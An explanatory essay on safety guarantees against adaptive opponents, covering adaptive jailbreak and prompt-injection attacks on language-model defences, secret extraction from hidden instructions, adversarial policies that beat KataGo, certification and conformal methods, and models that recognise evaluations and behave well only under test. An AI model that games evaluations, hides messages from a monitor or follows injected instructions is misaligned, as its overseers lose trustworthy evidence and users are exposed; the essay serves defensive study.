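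The remaining approach is to adapt, so that most of the burden arises only when there are signs of trouble. Tsallis-INF does this for bandits. With the refined loss estimate, the leading term of its bound against an adversary is within a factor of 15 of the best possible, according to Zimmert and Seldin. Cunningham and colleagues describe a new system that applies the same idea to computing. It screens every conversation with a test that needs little extra computing because it uses numbers Claude already computes, and sends only about 5.5% of the traffic to a more demanding classifier. This reduces the extra computing to 3.5% of what the older system needed. In Bunzel's comparison, the CIFAR-10 model that comes closest to the best ordinary model, among those facing the stronger attack, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and falls short by 4.3 points.

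Adapting requires a chance to respond before the damage is done. A crew that discovers at sea that its ship is overloaded can't go back and choose a lighter cargo.

### When losses are permanent

A break-even calculation based on averages suits decisions that repeat many times and losses that later gains can make up for. Suppose an overload would sink the ship in the cargo problem. Full protection costs 223 more than a budget of 36.8. If the true probability of an overload is 0.57%, full protection is worth the price once the loss from a sinking exceeds about 39,000, or seven times the value of the cargo. Over 500 voyages at that risk, the chance of at least one overload is 94%. An owner with only one ship would also lose all income from later voyages, which a per-voyage average doesn't include.

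Very large losses also make it hard to check whether q is below the break-even probability. If a hostile change made the committed learner lose 1,000,000 instead of 1,940, committing would be better only if q were below about 0.015%. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 20,000 independent games without such a change, and an opponent could still start attacking afterwards. This difficulty is the strongest reason to accept the extra loss from caution without first estimating how likely an attack is.

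Caution can also do permanent harm. If a classifier of medical scans lost as much accuracy as the CIFAR-10 models, 76 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong result, and some might die of a disease that an ordinary model would have found. A refused question about a poison may come from a doctor treating a patient. These harms can also fall mainly on a few people. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their low-compute screening method on its own, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so an average refusal rate may understate the effect on scientists.

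A worst-case analysis can miss the harms of caution if its uncertainty set contains only the dangers of acting. Even a small reduction, such as leaving out 5.5% of a cargo for safety, can do harm if the cargo is medicine for a town cut off by floods. The planner also has to consider the case in which patients needed the items left behind.

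## Do safety tests of AI systems hold up against attackers who adapt?

Whether caution is worthwhile depends partly on how often a less cautious system would fail, which developers usually estimate by testing. Testing on randomly drawn inputs can give a precise estimate of the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn the same way.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n inputs pass, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining value satisfies

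(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system handles 3,000 inputs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million inputs without a failure. The inputs must also be drawn independently. If the system always responds to an input in the same way, running the same 100 inputs 30 times each gives 3,000 results but only supports an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate.

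Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. A test with 3,000 inputs will find no failure 99.7% of the time. An attacker who makes a million independent tries will find at least one failure 63% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 is about 1 − 1/e. A low average failure rate therefore offers little protection if one failure is enough to reveal a password.

An attacker who uses the system's responses to guide the search can find a failure in far fewer tries than one who guesses at random. Suppose an input consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the system fails on only one of the 1,048,576 combinations. If each response reveals how many choices are right, the attacker can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the failure within 21 tries. Real systems give less precise feedback, so the search takes longer, but it can still be much faster than random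 guessing.

A static test uses inputs chosen without knowledge of the system being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the search for inputs to that system. Even an oblivious adversary is more dangerous than a static test, because it knows the learner's method.

### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on 12 defences for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce harmful content. Others target prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as an email. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general search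 methods not tailored to the defence.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the type of attack they thought most likely to succeed. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated inputs, scored the results and used the scores to guide the next inputs. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people looked for failures. Because automatic graders can make mistakes, the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

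| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions to the model | 3 | over 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that screens text | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that attackers supposedly don't know about | 2 | 95% for one, and the other failed every time |

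Attacks on one training-based defence succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time when the attacker adapted. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Against one hidden check, attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

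Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested each one largely under the conditions its developers had used. They also compare the training results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Only searching for the worst input during adversarial training, as in the minimax problem described earlier, produced meaningful robustness, and this covers only the kinds of attack included in the search.

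### Adaptive tests in 2026

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference between static and adaptive attacks on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. They compared the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged across defences, the success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

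The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have been too expensive, so they used only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases. The defence that failed 96% of the time in the test by Nasr and colleagues failed at most 50% of the time here. The two tests used different models, cases and attacks, so an adaptive success rate reflects the particular attacker as well as the defence.

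He and colleagues also propose a defence that trains a model to check, at each step, whether its next action serves the user's task. Each of six types of adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. These results are promising, but most of the 12 defences also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

*AutoDojo* (2026) presents a benchmark that searches afresh for attacks against whichever defence is in place. If a developer trains a detector on the attacks the benchmark found, it searches for new ones that the improved detector misses. The most robust defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a rule might let an agent take the account number for a payment only from its user, never from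 an incoming email.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measures how long defences last. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. One defence places security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. In 25 rounds, the attacker extracted a fragment of the instructions but no secrets. If those 250 attacks had been independent draws, the rule of three would put the rate of leaked secrets below about 1.2%. In a longer run, the attacker got an almost complete leak in round 277. One leak in about 2,770 attacks is a rate of about 0.04%, well below that limit, but a single leak was enough for the attacker to succeed.

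Four other defences failed between rounds 39 and 247. Only the set-ups with an output filter had no leaks. This filter is ordinary program code outside the model that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none extracted a complete secret.

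The experiment would have missed any leak that reworded the secret, because the filter and the scoring both look for exact text. Such a leak would pass the filter and go uncounted. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The result also doesn't show that a check outside the model is always enough. A defence that screened incoming messages, partly with fixed rules, was the first to fail. Requests are harder to screen because they can take endless forms, whereas the output filter only has to look for a known piece of text.

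### How superhuman Go programs lost

The board game Go looks like a favourable case for robustness, because the best programs play better than any human and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a minimax strategy, which no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to its network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's weights. The first program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under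 the computer scoring rules.

The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training. The new opponent exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, while KataGo still predicted that it would win. This opponent was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. The opponent played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

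KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. A version of KataGo trained on such positions never lost to the original opponent, so it would have passed a test against a fixed opponent. The opponent was then trained further against this version, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, and won 92% of the games.

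The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. More search helped KataGo, as the last attacker in the series won 90% of games at a lower search setting but 42% when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

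The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which mainly combine information from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attack still worked, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

Later results are better but inconclusive. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This was a static test on 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used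 to get wrong. But David Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because rings of stones can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for training examples to cover.

KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a service that analyses Go games, reports much stronger analysis with fewer errors in complicated fights. Apparently, no one has published a test that trains a new opponent against these networks. Stronger average play is weak evidence that such an opponent would fail, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the first opponents trained to beat it.

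### Attackers with limited means

Adaptive tests can overstate the practical risk. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how much computing it takes to break it. A real attacker may give up if an attack takes more effort than it is worth, and defences can increase that effort. *Beyond the Board*, an article about the Go experiments, reports that new attacks were harder to find against the defended programs and required more computing. When Deep and colleagues tested models without any added defence, an attacker took ten rounds to extract everything from two commercial models, but 300 rounds to reach its best result against a third, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

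Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence which fails after a day of computing on a cluster of processors does not offer security comparable to encryption. The attacker may also need to do that computing only once. Discovering the strategy that beat KataGo took a lot of computing, but human players could then copy it without repeating the search.

A service can also limit the number of attempts. If each independent try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an account limited to 100 tries has a 0.01% chance of succeeding. But an attacker with 10,000 such accounts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

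Detection can be more effective because each failed attempt adds to the attacker's risk. Suppose every attack has a 1% chance of alerting the service, which then shuts the attacker out permanently. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the attacker needed about 390 attacks to break the weakest of the five single defences and 2,770 to break the strongest. The chance of avoiding detection would be about 2% over 390 attacks and practically zero over 2,770. Even detectors that fail against a determined search can therefore be useful, and Nasr and colleagues accept that such detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

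These protections depend on where the attacker practises. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that models run on a user's own computer lack the abuse detection that online services have. An attacker can search on a private copy as long as necessary, then try only the best result on the real target. The Go opponents trained this way on a copy of KataGo, and their strategy also worked against programs they had never played.

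Blocking new attacks quickly is another way to limit the damage. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the Go researchers' summary, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy", and suggests that a working defence might build on this. A service that detects and blocks each new attack within hours could keep losses small even if it always has more weaknesses. This doesn't help if the first successful attack is disastrous.

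Some defences hold, within a stated scope, however long an attacker searches for a way around them. Erase-and-Check, a method that Pratap and colleagues examined, guards against text added to the end of a harmful request. It deletes the last word or word fragment, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the added text is no longer than the limit, one of the deletions restores the original request. The method therefore detects the attack at least as reliably as the filter detects the request alone, whatever the added text says.

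The guarantee does not apply if the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it. Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. Changing how many words Erase-and-Check could delete did not affect the attacks' success rate. A filter for statistically unusual text detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records, and a conversation monitor missed 87.9% of the successful ones. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the defences, but they succeeded because they were outside the conditions the defences' designers had assumed.

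## What must a safety guarantee for an AI system state to hold against an opponent?

Defences against jailbreaks failed on prompts that their designers had not allowed for. Developers can expose such gaps by stating their assumptions as part of the safety claim. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on a personal website, describes a charity's AI agent that can read donor records and send emails but must not disclose confidential details. If nothing leaks in 10,000 tests, people may conclude anything from "we saw no leak in these tests" to "the agent cannot leak", but the tests alone don't justify the stronger conclusion.

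### Rewriting "fails less than 0.1% of the time"

Suppose the supplier claims that the agent "fails less than 0.1% of the time". By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, so the claim is sound for independent requests drawn the same way as the tests. But it leaves five questions open, and the answers differ for staff and for an attacker.

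| Question | Claim about ordinary use | Claim about an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | Staff, in the course of their work | Anyone who can email the agent |
| What can they observe? | Makes little difference, since they aren't looking for failures | The agent's code and every reply |
| How many attempts do they have? | Any number, since the claim is about a rate | 100,000 messages |
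| What stays fixed? | The agent and the mix of requests | The agent, its tools and its permissions |
| Every case or an average? | An average over requests | The chance of even one leak in all the attempts |

The supplier could then claim that a person who knows the agent's code, sends it 100,000 emails and sees every reply has at most a 0.1% chance of obtaining any donor's record, as long as the agent, its tools and its permissions stay the same. The supplier also has to define a leak, including whether a reworded record counts.

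The new claim is far stronger than the original. If the 100,000 messages were independent tries, each could have at most about a one-in-100-million chance of causing a leak, and showing this would take about 300 million tests without a leak. Even those tests would not account for an attacker who learns from the replies. The supplier therefore needs evidence about how the system works. For instance, if the part that answers outside emails has no access to donor records, no message can make it reveal them.

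### Certified robustness: any change within a fixed distance

A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for every change to the input up to a stated size. Randomized smoothing provides such certificates by replacing a classifier's answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input, such as an image, and add random noise to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
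3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose the noise in each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p. If an opponent moves the image by a distance r, that answer still has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. The answer keeps winning as long as this exceeds one half, so the certificate covers every change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument works because the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered one overlap heavily, so no classifier can treat the two groups very differently.

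With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within that distance, an opponent could change all 3,072 colour values of a small photograph by about 0.01 each, or change a single value by 0.58.

The tester has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the certified distance is 0.62 with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies it is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing extends the distance by only about half. The 0.1% chance of error also matters if an opponent can submit many images, since up to 10 in 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. A certificate shows only that the answer won't change within the certified distance, not that the answer is correct.

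*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes randomized smoothing as the most scalable certification method, but as impractical for large models when it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. The paper adapts the method to free-text answers by sorting them into classes, and studies how the certified distance shrinks with fewer samples. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification suits individual components such as image encoders. Current guarantees largely do not cover how a model combines images with text, generates its answer and follows instructions.

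Some certificates do not cover opponents. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random, meaning-preserving changes to prompts. Its certificates suit users who phrase the same question differently, but not attackers, who can choose a phrasing that fails.

### Conformal prediction: a chosen rate of misses

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts how long each packet will take on a route. The sender records the size of the model's error on 99 past packets and takes the 90th smallest. The range for the next packet is the prediction plus or minus that amount.

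The guarantee requires the 100 packets to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution satisfy this. The new packet's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the range with 90% probability. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model makes the range wider.

An opponent who can delay the new packet breaks exchangeability. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, therefore treats its conformal ranges as having no coverage guarantee under attack. Hu and Su's *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured coverage when someone manipulates the context in which language models answer questions. The answer sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 74% of the time. In a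 related test, coverage fell from 87% to 47% on a vulnerable group of questions, while the overall average was still 76%.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. Their method adjusts the miss rate it aims for, αₜ, after every round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the desired miss rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range. If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next round cannot be a miss. If αₜ rises above 1, the range is empty and a miss is certain. This keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. Since the total change in αₜ is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, that difference is at most

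(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/γ.

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, the limit is 181, so over 10,000 rounds the method has between 819 and 1,181 misses on any sequence of outcomes. In tests on the volatility of 12 stocks, its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

But an opponent can decide when the misses happen. If it makes the first 1,800 outcomes easy to cover, αₜ rises from 0.1 to 1. The opponent can then cause more than 220 misses in a row without violating the bound. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, which depend on how much the data shift.

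Protection against arbitrary sequences can also make the method worse on random data. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) compare the method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and misses with exactly the intended probability in every round. At a 10% miss rate, even the ideal method's number of misses over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 30. To satisfy a rule that allows much less variation, a method must depart from the ideal ranges just to correct the count.

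Gui and colleagues study methods that must make the gap between the actual and desired miss rates shrink like T^(−β) on every sequence. They prove that, on random data, the best such method disagrees with the ideal one in about √T rounds if β is at most ½, and in about T^β rounds if β is larger. When β is at most ½, the guarantee does not change how fast disagreements grow, because learning an unknown distribution already takes √T of them. They attain this rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the number of misses is about to break the limit.

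### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a guarantee with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

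They argue that testing is inadequate when people actively try to break a system, or when its use changes the conditions it was tested in. For example, a self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but human drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. The world model can allow for this by including a set of possible human behaviours, and the proof must then hold for each of them, as in robust optimization.

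A safety proof is reliable only to the extent that its model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. An opponent makes ε harder to justify, because it can steer the system towards situations that the model describes badly.

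Critics doubt that good enough models are possible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on direct threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and why. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

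Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Ammann also suggests proving safety for short periods, monitoring whether events match the model, and switching to a simpler backup system if they don't. The proof would then only have to show that the backup can still recover, which is easier than proving that the advanced system is always safe.

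Because the guarantee is conditional on the model, it makes sense to check the model during use, despite Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The more serious difficulty is that the monitor must detect a mismatch between the model and the environment while recovery is still possible, and an opponent may be able to falsify the monitor's observations.

Proofs have recently become much easier to produce for software and hardware, where engineers can describe the system almost completely. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one specialist, using AI through consumer subscriptions, built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on the 2024 proposal, has changed direction partly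 for this reason. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple explains that general AI models were advancing so fast that it no longer seemed worthwhile to train specialised ones. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first focus. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only with such proofs.

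Progress is slower for AI agents that take instructions in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of instructions into formal rules usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. A system can then be proven to follow a rule that nobody intended. The review finds evidence of real-world deployment only for run-time monitoring, whose guarantees cover one or a few steps ahead.

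| Guarantee | What an opponent may choose | What must hold | Failures that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Any change within the certified distance | The noise stays hidden until the input is fixed | Larger changes, answers that were already wrong, and a few false certificates |
| Conformal prediction | Nothing | Old and new data are exchangeable | A share α of cases |
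| Adaptive conformal prediction | Every outcome | The method sees each true outcome | A share α of rounds, possibly many in a row |
| World-model proof | Anything the model allows | The model covers what really happens | Events outside the model and harms missing from the specification |

### When one failure is too many

Regret and coverage bounds allow failures as long as they are rare enough on average. Suppose a loss of 1 means an irreversible disaster, and some arm never causes one. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3's bound still allows an expected loss of 167, even though a single disaster would end the game.

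A falling failure rate doesn't solve this. Suppose a system that has avoided disaster so far has a chance of 1/(t + 1) of causing one in round t. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, this chance is 0.088%, so the system "fails less than 0.1% of the time". But its chance of getting through all 10,000 rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10,000/10,001 = 1/10,001.

Even a limit on the total risk may not be enough. If the chance of disaster in round t is 1/(t + 1)², the chances add up to less than 0.65 over any number of rounds, yet the system has about a 50% chance of eventually causing a disaster. Keeping the sum of the chances below 0.001 is enough to keep the overall probability of disaster below 0.1%.

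Coverage bounds have the same limitation. Reducing the miss rate of ordinary conformal prediction to one in a million takes at least 999,999 past examples. With fewer, the predicted range must include every possible outcome, which makes it useless.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds irreversible harm into the objective. In its model, an agent's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its score is the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is a human mentor's score minus the agent's. The paper requires total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas an ordinary √T bound guarantees only that average regret does.

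An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot achieve this, much as no learner can keep policy regret low against an opponent that permanently punishes one particular first move. The agent is therefore allowed to ask its mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, unless the agent keeps asking at a constant rate, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

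They also give a method that achieves the goal while asking the mentor for help less and less often. It assumes that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It also requires the set of policies the mentor might be following to have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the opponent cannot choose inputs precisely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as acting alone in familiar situations and asking for help in others.

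If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the inputs. But it only makes the agent almost as safe as its mentor. If an attacker can deceive or impersonate the mentor, the agent will learn to act dangerously.

### When the tested system responds to the test

Testers usually assume that a system treats a test input like any other. *AI safety*, a page of news summaries from AIAIAI.FYI, reports that recent models sometimes recognise evaluations, and that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly do so and adapt their answers.

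Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on its failure rate in use. The tester usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reveal it.

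One remedy is to test the model on real requests in real working conditions, so that it has no sign of a test to detect. This is risky when a failure would do immediate harm. Another is to treat the model itself as the opponent and seek a guarantee that holds whatever it does. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach allows this because the verifier can check each proposed action without knowing how the model produced it.

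A model could still pass on a hidden message by choosing among several safe answers. In a reply, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence.

### What safety cases and official guidance ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires formal proofs to have traceable assumptions and to match the system as built. Those assumptions could include an attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, but the paper's criteria for proofs do not mention either.

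The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in AI regulation, including evidence of safety before release, independent verification of safety claims, and the definition of harms and acceptable risks. The list has no separate item for a standard description of the attacker. Without such a description, two developers could both submit evidence that their systems are safe, even if one ran a static test and the other ran months of adaptive attacks.

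### When monitoring and repair are enough

For harms that people can undo, a guarantee against every attack may be unnecessary. Suppose that every week attackers find a new way to trick a shop's AI agent into giving refunds. Each trick works 20 times before the shop blocks it, and each false refund costs £50. The shop loses about £52,000 a year, and it does not need a proof about the AI model to decide whether to accept that loss.

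Statistical methods can support this approach. *CORA* (2026) uses a form of conformal prediction to limit how often an agent operating a phone takes harmful actions. The user sets the limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose AI assistant may fail an automatic check on at most 5% of the answers it releases. The hospital can't rely on a long-run average, because an early cluster of errors would breach its contract.

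The method releases an answer only if the assistant's confidence meets a threshold, and it chooses that threshold using a series of imaginary bets. Each candidate threshold has a stake that grows when an answer meeting the threshold passes the check and shrinks when one fails. If a threshold's true failure rate were always 5% or more, its stake would have at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, so a stake that grows that much is good evidence that its threshold is safe.

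If the assistant's reliability doesn't change too much, then with high probability the share of failures among the N answers released so far always stays below 5% plus a margin of order 1/√N. Ignoring constants, the margin is 10 percentage points after 100 answers and 1 point after 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest at the start.

The limit also applies only to errors that the automatic check can detect. A wrong dose that passes the check could kill a patient, and later correct answers would not undo that. Whether monitoring and repair are enough can depend on how developers release a system. A company can fix a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights that attackers have already downloaded.
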